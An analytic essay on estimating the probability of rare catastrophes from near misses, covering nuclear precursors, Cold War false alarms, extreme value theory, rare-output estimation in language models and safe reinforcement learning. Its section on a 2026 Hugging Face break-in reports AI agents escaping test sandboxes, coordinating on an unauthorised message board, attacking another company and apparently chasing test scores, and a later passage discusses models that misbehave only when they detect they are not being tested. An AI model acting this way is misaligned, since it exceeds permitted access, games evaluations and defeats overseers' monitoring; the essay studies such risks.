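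The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 reports for 2024, of which 24 were analysed further. Analysts identified ten precursors, one of them from an inspection rather than a report. The ten-year total of 74 was the lowest in the programme's history, and the NRC concluded that its oversight remained effective. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk, since a single serious event could have carried more risk than the other 72 combined.

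The threshold also excludes some events that carried risk. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana and cut part of its power. The analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million. They did not count the fire as a precursor, because the threshold for a shutdown at that plant is 18 in a million.

### One fire, two probabilities

In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. Its operators opened relief valves by remote control and cooled the core with pumps that normally do other jobs. The core was unharmed, but the NRC now puts the probability of core damage that day at 0.4, the highest for any precursor since at least 1972.

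The programme's first study, published in 1982, had given 0.39. The nuclear industry's own safety institute, INPO, went through the same event tree and got less than 0.004. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, compared the two. (They worked for a contractor that had done much of the study.) Most of the gap comes from three judgements about the fire:

| What might have failed | First study | INPO |
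|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 100% | 5% |
| Lowering the pressure so that other pumps could work | 25% | 6% |
| Low-pressure cooling | 10% | 1% |
| Core damage by these steps | 33% | 0.35% |

The last row is the first probability multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other two steps fails. Both groups had the same facts about the fire, including how it ended. They disagreed about how easily it could have ended differently, and the fire happened only once. Basin and colleagues attributed the disagreement to a systematic difference in outlook. INPO gave a lower probability than the study for all but one of the events it reassessed.

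The study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors, and added up their probabilities to get between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. It counted Three Mile Island as a precursor with a probability of 1. That accident alone, in 432 reactor-years, gives 2.3 per 1,000, which is more than the lower end of the range and about half of the upper end. The near misses therefore added less to the estimate than one might expect from the number of reports. Basin and colleagues thought the method reasonable for ranking events but warned against using the total as a forecast, because many of the events had led to repairs. A precursor that leads to a repair is evidence about the plant as it was before the repair.

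### Did the defences work or nearly fail?

At Browns Ferry, a candle started a fire that disabled a reactor's entire emergency cooling, but operators kept the core cool with the equipment they had left. Like every near miss, this can be read as bad news or good news about safety. It suggests that accidents like this start more often than people thought, but also that the defences against them are better.

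Suppose two owners each watch a robot make 1,000 crossings, in which it slips once and recovers. Both had thought it equally likely that 1% or 50% of slips become falls. A recovery is about twice as likely in the first case, so both lower their average estimate from 25.5% to 17.4%. But the first owner had expected one slip in 10,000 crossings and the second had expected one in 100. If each gives that expectation as much weight as one observed slip, their estimates of the danger change as follows:

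| | Expected slips | Slips after updating | Chance of a fall per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,500 | from 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 32,000 |
| Second owner | 1 in 100 | 1 in 550 | from 1 in 390 to 1 in 3,200 |

The first owner is right to be more worried than before, and the second is right to be less worried, mostly because of the 999 crossings without a slip. It also matters how the slip ended. If a safety rail caught the robot, the rail will probably catch it again, but if its foot happened to land on a root, the recovery is much weaker evidence that it would recover from another slip.

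People seem to give too much weight to the good outcome of a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the manager about the same after the lucky escape as after the success, and more harshly after the failure. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through bad weather. All of them knew the probability of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

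The second result is clearly a mistake only because the participants knew the probability, so the rover's luck gave them no new information about it. Someone who did not know the probability would have been right to lower their estimate, like the player in the revolver game after an empty shot. The experiment with the manager is closer to ordinary practice, where a lucky escape also reveals a flaw that somebody should repair. Dillon and Tinsley later worked with Cronin and found that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was described as one that had been avoided.

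Accident investigators tend to choose the first description. RAIB (2026), the annual report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, states that "a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident", and cites a track worker killed by a train in Hertfordshire that March. The claim is true if the near misses continue and each has some fixed chance of becoming an accident, but it gives no estimate of how many near misses will come first.

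### False alarms in the Cold War

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning of an attack. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of American missiles, eventually five in total. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about half sure.

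None of these three alarms led to a launch. Even if they were independent and equally dangerous, that record would rule out only a probability of war above 63% per alarm, at the 95% level. The decomposition therefore needs an event tree, and the tree for 1983 has at least three branches. Another officer might have reported a real attack, the high command might have believed it, and the leadership might have ordered a launch within minutes. If these branches had probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the alarm had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war. With 10%, 5% and 1%, it had a 1 in 20,000 chance. The historical record rules out neither set of numbers, because events never reached the second branch.

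The details still help to show how near each miss was. In 1979, the check that exposed the error was part of the system's design, and it would probably have worked with different officers on duty. In 1983, the warning came before ground radar could confirm or refute it, so more depended on Petrov's judgement, and 1983 looks like the nearer miss. The probability of disaster also depends on the political situation. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the same false signal in a calmer year might have worried his superiors less.

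As in the *Anthropic Shadow* model, survival is evidence only about the probability that an alarm leads to war. Three survived alarms are therefore very weak evidence that alarms rarely lead to war.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to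 have been to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in actually happened, so it is a precursor only to something worse, such as agents doing vast damage that nobody can undo, or continuing to run where nobody can stop them. To estimate how often such an outcome would occur, one would need its probability given that agents of this ability have escaped a test and entered another organisation's systems. If there were 20 comparable break-ins a year, a probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean one catastrophe every 500 years on average, while a probability of 1 in 100 would mean one every five years.

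Nobody has this number, partly because nobody has drawn the event tree. Drawing it would require knowing which safeguards still stood between the agents and serious harm, and how likely each was to fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, says that how effective the safeguards were and how far the compromise extended were both outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also had no access to the model mainly responsible, so they could not rerun the episode with a different task or more time to see how far it would have gone.

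A safeguard may not have ended the attack. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at once. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that uncovered the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. In the event tree, monitoring therefore can't be the safeguard that stopped the agents on 12 July.

The incident can be read as reassuring, since the agents were preoccupied with their test scores, and OpenAI reports that they obtained limited private data and did not affect its customers. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed an unauthorised message board and internet access in late May. In early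 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing before it understood the wider significance. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the effect resembles the pattern in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in that a precursor to a more serious incident was treated as a solved problem.

The first factor is also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. A log like the NRC's would show how often agents escape and whether the rate is rising. It would be less useful for estimating the second factor. Fifty incidents without a catastrophe would rule out only probabilities above about 6% per incident, the same weak bound as for the surgeon with 50 operations, and the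 incidents would involve different models under different safeguards. OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards, which should lower the probability, but more capable models would tend to raise it.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal view, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Precursors are useful as evidence only while most of them stop short of catastrophe. If later agents can get from a first breach to irreversible harm before anyone notices, the probability that a breach leads to such harm will be close to 1, and an estimate based on earlier, harmless breaches will be much too low.

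## Extrapolating from milder failures to extreme ones

Counting slips gives a 5 cm stumble and a 50 cm slide the same weight. If the robot also logs how far it slides each time, its owner can estimate the chance that a slip becomes a fall without needing an event tree. It is the chance that a slide is long enough to reach the edge. No slide in the log is that long, so the owner has to extrapolate from the shorter ones. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Engineers use it to choose the height of a dyke from river records that contain no flood that high.

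### Why the largest values follow a few shapes

The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what is measured. The largest of many measurements also tends to follow a standard shape, because records over different periods must be consistent with each other. For example, the longest slide of a year is the longest of twelve monthly records. If the distribution of records over long periods settles into a fixed shape, the largest of twelve such records must follow the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Mathematicians proved in the first half of the twentieth century that only three families of curves do this. In the first, values have an upper limit. In the second, the *Gumbel* family, each equal step up the scale eventually makes a value rarer by about the same factor. In the third, the tail is *heavy*: it thins out so slowly that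 values many times larger than any yet seen remain plausible.

Keeping only the monthly records would waste most of the log. Analysts therefore often choose a high threshold and use every value above it. A companion theorem gives the approximate chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y:

(1 + ξ × y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the *shape parameter*. If ξ is negative, no value can lie more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so doubling y squares the small probability. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. With ξ = 0.2, doubling a large y divides the probability by only about 32.

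Suppose the log contains 100 slides longer than 10 cm, the longest of them 60 cm, and the edge is 6 metres away. Three curves describe the log well:

| | Recorded | Upper limit (ξ = −0.1, σ = 11) | Exponential (ξ = 0, σ = 10) | Heavy (ξ = 0.2, σ = 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides over 15 cm | 60 | 63 | 61 | 57 |
| Slides over 20 cm | 37 | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| Slides over 30 cm | 14 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
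| Slides over 40 cm | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Chance that a slide exceeds 1 m | – | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 290 |
| Chance that a slide exceeds 6 m | – | 0 | 1 in 4 × 10^25 | 1 in 730,000 |

A standard test of fit would not reject any of the three curves. Yet for a slide ten times longer than any in the log, the heavy curve gives a small but real risk, the exponential curve gives a negligible one, and the curve with an upper limit gives none. With 100 slides, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell the curves apart. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10,000 slides. The owner could get more data by lowering the threshold, but the theorem holds only far out in the tail, and ordinary stumbles may follow a different curve.

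Missing records also distort the fit. Suppose the edge is only 40 cm away, the exponential curve is correct, and the owner has only the logs of robots that returned. Those logs contain no slide over 40 cm, because every robot that slid that far fell. The logged slides that pass the threshold exceed it by an average of 8.4 cm instead of 10. If the owner fits an exponential curve to them, the estimated chance of a fatal slide is 2.8% instead of 5%. The owner can remove this bias by accounting for the 40 cm cut-off in the likelihood. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, a single robot that reasons from its own complete log needs no such correction, because its evidence includes having survived every slide.

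### Forecasting the worst query

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A developer who tests 1,000 queries once each may see no failure, then release the model to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) replaces the yes-or-no result of each test with the query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Like the length of a slide, this probability measures how close a query came to producing a failure, even when none occurred.

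Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, where one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 exceeds about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 exceeds about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no failure, but a user who found the worst of 100,000 queries could expect to succeed within about 60 attempts.

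The power law comes from extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is then a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores in the test. Because the assumption fixes the tail's shape in advance, they estimate only the line's slope and height. They leave testing how well other shapes fit to future work.

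For their main experiment, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They drew test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were that accurate. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

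They compared the Gumbel method with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so that typical queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The bell-curve forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The gap widened for forecasts of the share of queries that would pass a fixed danger level that no test query had passed. The bell-curve forecasts were then off by three to four orders of magnitude on average, and the Gumbel forecasts by about 0.8.

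Even if each query is unlikely to elicit a failure, the chance of at least one failure can become high when users send enough queries, just as a small hazard adds up over many steps. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of instructions, because its probability can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling. This misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce the key word more than half the time.

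### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

If each elicitation probability is tiny, measuring it takes many samples. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed by generating dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and giving each one less weight. If p(x) is the natural probability of case x and q(x) is the probability with which the experimenter generates it, each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x).

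Suppose the robot falls only in frost. Frost occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and 10% of crossings in frost end in a fall, so the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per crossing. A thousand crossings simulated with frost at its usual frequency would probably contain no fall. If the simulator instead makes half of the days frosty, about 50 of the 1,000 crossings end in a fall. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall, so the estimated risk is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which equals the true risk of 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 crossings to produce as many falls.

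The method goes wrong when the experimenter misses a cause. Suppose fog is as common and as dangerous as frost, which doubles the true risk, but the simulator produces fog on only 1 day in 100,000. About 999 studies out of 1,000 then contain no fall in fog and estimate the risk at half its true value. In the remaining study, one fall in fog counts as 100 falls, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The average over all studies equals the true risk, but the owner runs only one study, and its results usually wouldn't reveal the problem.

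Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it "low probability estimation". They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and asked how often a small model would rank a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, with a limit of 65,536 runs. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, which ranked first in only about four of the 4.3 billion runs.

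Their importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing the input would affect the target token's score, to steer sampling towards inputs that produce that token. The other methods didn't look for such inputs. One of them split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and combined each first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than the other methods, and both kinds of method did better than direct sampling.

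In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same test and found that the methods make different kinds of error, which this ranking does not show. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a curve fitted to the known answers, which a developer would not have. The method that recombines internal states avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method that was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the recombining method on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. It lost when they penalised underestimates heavily, because the recombining method's tendency to overestimate then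 helped it avoid the larger penalties.

### From single tokens to harmful answers

Later work studied whole answers instead of single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with less computation, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them.

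Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the unsafe version instead, by adjusting the model's weights until the event became common. Most of their events are harmless, such as a given word appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens, because these allow a precise check. At every step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the target word's probabilities until it first appears gives a reference value, even if the word never appears. The training takes 38,400 sampled texts per event, so the method is worthwhile only for very rare events. For one word sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling still took less computation.

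Milder failures can also be used to estimate the probability of extreme ones in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often random prompts make a model write at enormous length. They ran 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest answers, and varied those to generate a new group of prompts whose answers were all at least as long as the shortest one kept. Then they repeated the process. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-offs over three rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group passed the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of passing the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 answers. An event tree also multiplies conditional probabilities, but here the experimenters measured each one. The method doesn't require access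 to the model's internals.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea within a single answer. They paused many half-written texts at intervals, copied those that seemed to be heading towards the rare event, dropped some of the others, and adjusted the weights to keep the total probability the same. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling over questions to compare models that almost never make mistakes. Among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

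| | What it estimates | Rarest events compared with a reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to a given question | About 1 in 10,000 | Agrees with direct sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Chance that given words or profanity appear in a text | About 1 in a billion | For the rarest word events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15, from 128 samples after training |
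| Liu and colleagues | Chance of a toxic story or a harmful answer | About 1 in 80,000 | Average of 40 runs within 1% to 4% for the best settings |
| Eshra and colleagues | Chance that a random prompt causes an endless or repetitive answer | Four cases, none of them in the deeper tail | Average estimate within the 95% interval from direct sampling |

The 1% to 4% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the reference value for that story is itself uncertain by more than a quarter. It came from about a million direct samples, of which only about 13 were toxic. Single runs also varied by more than the quantity they were estimating. Yang and colleagues give the most demanding test, but their models had 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They also warn that well-behaved weights in a sample can't show that the unsafe version covers every path to the event,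 which is the missing-fog problem.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates the distribution of a network's outputs from its weights, layer by layer, without sampling. Its advantage over direct sampling grows as the event being estimated gets rarer. So far, the method works for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

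Developers often look for failures by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show whether users will encounter it once in a thousand queries or once in a trillion, because the searcher chose the input to produce the failure. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs.

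Finding failures and estimating their frequency overlap, since an importance sampler has to find failures to count them. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the experimenter can calculate p(x)/q(x) for the inputs it finds. But frequency can also be easy to estimate when examples are infeasible to find. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string. Treating the output as random gives a probability of 1 in 2^256, while a method that had to find an example first would estimate zero.

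The harm determines whether finding one example of a failure matters more than estimating how often failures occur. If a single occurrence would be intolerable and the weakness is easy to fix, one example is enough reason to fix it. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer needs to know how often failures occur, including those that no search has found.

### When the extreme event has another cause

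Extrapolating from milder failures to extreme ones assumes that the same process produces both. Importance sampling doesn't need milder failures, but its estimate holds only for the distribution of inputs or outputs that the experimenter specified.

A new mechanism breaks the first assumption. Suppose the slope below the robot's path is gravel for one metre and ice from there to the edge, and that no slide stops once it reaches the ice. The chance of a fall is then the chance of sliding one metre, which the exponential curve puts at 1 in 8,100, compared with 1 in 4 × 10^25 for a slide of six metres. No slide in the log reached the ice, so the curve still fits the log well. No test of fit could reveal the mistake, and more slides on gravel would only make the owner more confident in the wrong estimate.

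Wu and Hilton discuss a similar possibility for AI systems, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and misbehaves only when it finds none. Its failures in testing would then not help predict its failures in use. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to include, with some probability, any input it might meet in use, and estimating the probability that it does something catastrophic. An estimate above zero would be a warning, but it would not predict how often the catastrophe would happen in use, because real inputs would follow a different distribution.

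Even small changes to the inputs can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. If only one user in 10,000 chose the second wording, the average risk would be about 20 times higher than with the first wording alone. Eshra and colleagues used a second language model to help generate their random prompts, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore use the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate failure rates in real use.

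Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk among queries they had set aside. But they had 25 versions of each question and divided them at random, so almost every query they set aside had another version of the same question in the test set. Their result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar questions more than for new subjects. Jones and colleagues did not test any change in the kind of query, and they note that people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it.

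A forecast also depends on what the experimenter chose to measure. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a very toxic story, then widened the definition to include milder ones. Two methods had concentrated their sampling on the original event and rarely produced the newly included stories, so reusing their samples gave estimates about 60% too low. Liu and colleagues' own method, which always samples from the original model, was within about 2% at its better settings.

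Widening the definition of a failure keeps the measurement on the same scale, but some extreme failures are not on that scale. A slide's length contains no information about falling rocks, and an elicitation probability measures how likely an answer is, not how many people it could harm. Eshra and colleagues could raise their target to 100,000 tokens and still measure how often models reached it, but deleting a company's database is not a more extreme case of writing a long answer. Yang and colleagues use deletion as an example of an event with no natural measure of progress towards it. They suggest making the agent issue delete commands more often, whether or not it has permission to carry them out. This could make deletion frequent enough to estimate, but only because the experimenter already knows that a delete command has to come first.

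## Learning about fatal outcomes from models, simulators and other agents

An experimenter who watches for delete commands already knows that deleting a database does harm, but a robot that has never fallen does not know that cliffs are dangerous. It can learn this only from failures that happened to a simulated copy of itself, to another robot whose runs were recorded, or to people who wrote about what they lost. The source matters because a method can seldom identify a danger that its source never encountered.

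### Failures in a simulator

A simulated robot can fall as often as its trainer likes, but it may not retain what it learned from the falls. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that repeated fatal mistakes they had already learned to avoid. The agents used deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates Q and trains on a sample of past steps. Once such an agent keeps away from an edge, falls become a tiny share of those steps, and further training can overwrite what the network learned from them. The agent then returns to the edge and has to fall again to relearn to avoid it. A larger penalty for falling doesn't prevent this, because the penalty drops out of the sample along with the falls.

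Adventure Seeker is a small game built to show the effect. The player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and earns a reward equal to that position at every step. Going past either end is fatal. A good policy climbs to some point short of the top and turns back. The network soon found such a policy, but with more training it lost it and began always moving up.

Their remedy, which they first proposed in 2016, is "intrinsic fear". A second network, the fear model, learns to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. After each fall, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier ones go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so falls never fade from its training data. Its output F lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the target for Q (discounting aside):

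y = r + max Q(next state, next action) − λ × F(next state)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 40 and a danger zone of five steps, every agent stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. Training the original network on more of its past catastrophes did not help.

The size of the danger zone mattered. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a five-step zone sometimes produced a fear model that detected danger exactly five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the zone to 20 steps. They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three, but in Seaquest they died about as often as agents without one.

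Lipton and colleagues proved that a fear penalty lowers reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that policy spends at most a share ε of its time there, a penalty with weight λ lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.04. If a robot's only route runs along the edge, ε is too large for the bound to be useful.

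The fear score is also a warning signal rather than an estimate of the hazard, because half of the fear model's examples come from the danger buffer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the states the robot visits leads to a fall. For a state equally typical of both buffers, a well-trained fear model gives a score of 0.5, although the true probability is 1 in 1,000. To estimate the hazard from the score, the designer would have to correct for how rarely the robot visits states that lead to a fall.

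*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated four-legged robot. Its *safety critic* is a network that estimates the probability that the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure. Like the survival mass, this is a learned chance of survival, but with a fixed cut-off instead of a discount. Each recorded state is labelled by what happened in the H steps after it, and a failure one step away counts for more than one near the end of the window. Failures have their own buffer, which supplies 80% of the training examples, again so that the critic doesn't forget them as the robot improves.

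The robot has five such critics and averages the lowest of their safety scores. If its intended action would reduce the safety score too quickly, a filter changes the action by roughly the smallest amount that prevents this. The filter also runs during training, and the robot learns to choose actions that need little correction.

Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground, then tested the robot with random movement errors, sudden shoves, and on uneven ground. Without a filter, the robot's success rate fell sharply even when movement errors were infrequent. A filter that looked only one step ahead helped, and the new filter generally helped more. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became so cautious that performance suffered.

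They also compared their critic with the method used by SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. When the robot was shoved on flat ground, their critic warned of a failure about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall's method. It missed fewer unsafe episodes (8% compared with 17%) but raised false alarms in more safe ones (7% compared with 2%). The extra third of a second of warning is worth those false alarms if the robot can still regain its balance. SafeFall needs less warning because it only switches the robot to a protective way of falling.

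Every failure in this training happened in a simulator, so the accuracy of the simulated physics limits the accuracy of the critic. Another version of the critic used the simulator's standard physics to look one step ahead. In one test on uneven ground with strong shoves, it predicted that safety would drop to about 0.5 when it actually stayed close to 1. That mistake caused needless corrections, and overestimating safety would have hidden a fall. Ju and colleagues leave fine-tuning on real-world data to future work, in which each new example of a failure would require a real robot to fall.

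### Failures in recorded data

Robots can also learn from other robots' recorded runs. Many do so by training a *world model*, which learns to predict what follows from an action. A common training method penalises the model by the square of its error, which can hide a possible disaster. Suppose a robot steps onto thin ice and is equally likely to cross, scored as 10, or to fall through, scored as 0. Predicting either 10 or 0 gives an average squared error of 50, while predicting 5 gives 25. Training therefore leads the model to predict 5, which matches neither outcome and gives a planner no sign that the robot might fall through.

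In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues prove that no amount of searching can make up for knowing only average outcomes. Two worlds can have the same averages although only one contains a trap. A planner that knows only the averages behaves identically in both, so it must lose time in at least one. When they let a planner with a single prediction consider at least 20 times as many plans, its success rate on four tasks rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, while their own method reached 81.4%.

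Contingent Latent Planning samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores the plan by its expected time to the goal. In one example, time is divided into chunks of five actions, and an episode lasts 50 chunks. The direct path across the ice takes 10 chunks, but half the time the robot falls through and is stuck until the episode ends. The expected time is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks. Going around the ice takes 20 chunks, so the robot takes the detour.

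The penalty for falling depends entirely on episode length. If episodes lasted 25 chunks, the crossing would take 17.5 chunks on average and the robot would choose the ice. The probability of a fall comes from the recorded falls, but the designer still decides how bad a fall is.

To score a future, the planner needs an estimate of the travel time from any state to any other, which it learns from pairs of recorded images. Training raises the estimate for randomly chosen pairs but limits it to one chunk for images one chunk apart in the same run. The estimates must also obey the triangle inequality, so the estimated time from A to C can't exceed the time from A to B plus the time from B to C. A chain of recorded moves therefore limits the estimated time from its start to its end.

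The robot can get from the ice into the water in one chunk, so the estimate for that trip stays at or below 1. No recorded run leads out of the water, so no data limits the estimate for the trip back, and it rises to a ceiling of about 50. The planner learns that the fall is irreversible without anyone labelling it a failure. This works only if the estimate can differ by direction. If the way out had to be as short as the way in, a fall would add at most one chunk to the estimated time to the goal. Success on four tasks averaged 61% with a symmetric estimate and 89% with the asymmetric one.

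The rule can mistake missing evidence for irreversibility. If every recorded robot walked down into a valley and stopped there, the valley would look like a trap, even if a good path led back up. The rule can also miss a disaster that looks like something harmless. In these tasks, failures are easy to recognise in an image because the robot or object freezes and turns dark, but a real robot with a burnt-out motor may look exactly like an idle one.

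Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, seven of them with an irreversible failure:

| Task | World model's published planner | Contingent Latent Planning | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an ice patch | 75% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Avoid a cracked floor at one of two doors | 39% | 83.5% | 79% |
| Find the unlocked door | 0% | 71% | 68.5% |
| Walk despite random pushes | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
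| Move an arm past a thin patch that breaks it | 60.5% | 92% | 79% |
| Move an arm past a wider patch | 57% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Push a block past a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42% |
| Push a block without falling into a pit | 46% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Carry a cube past a hole | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

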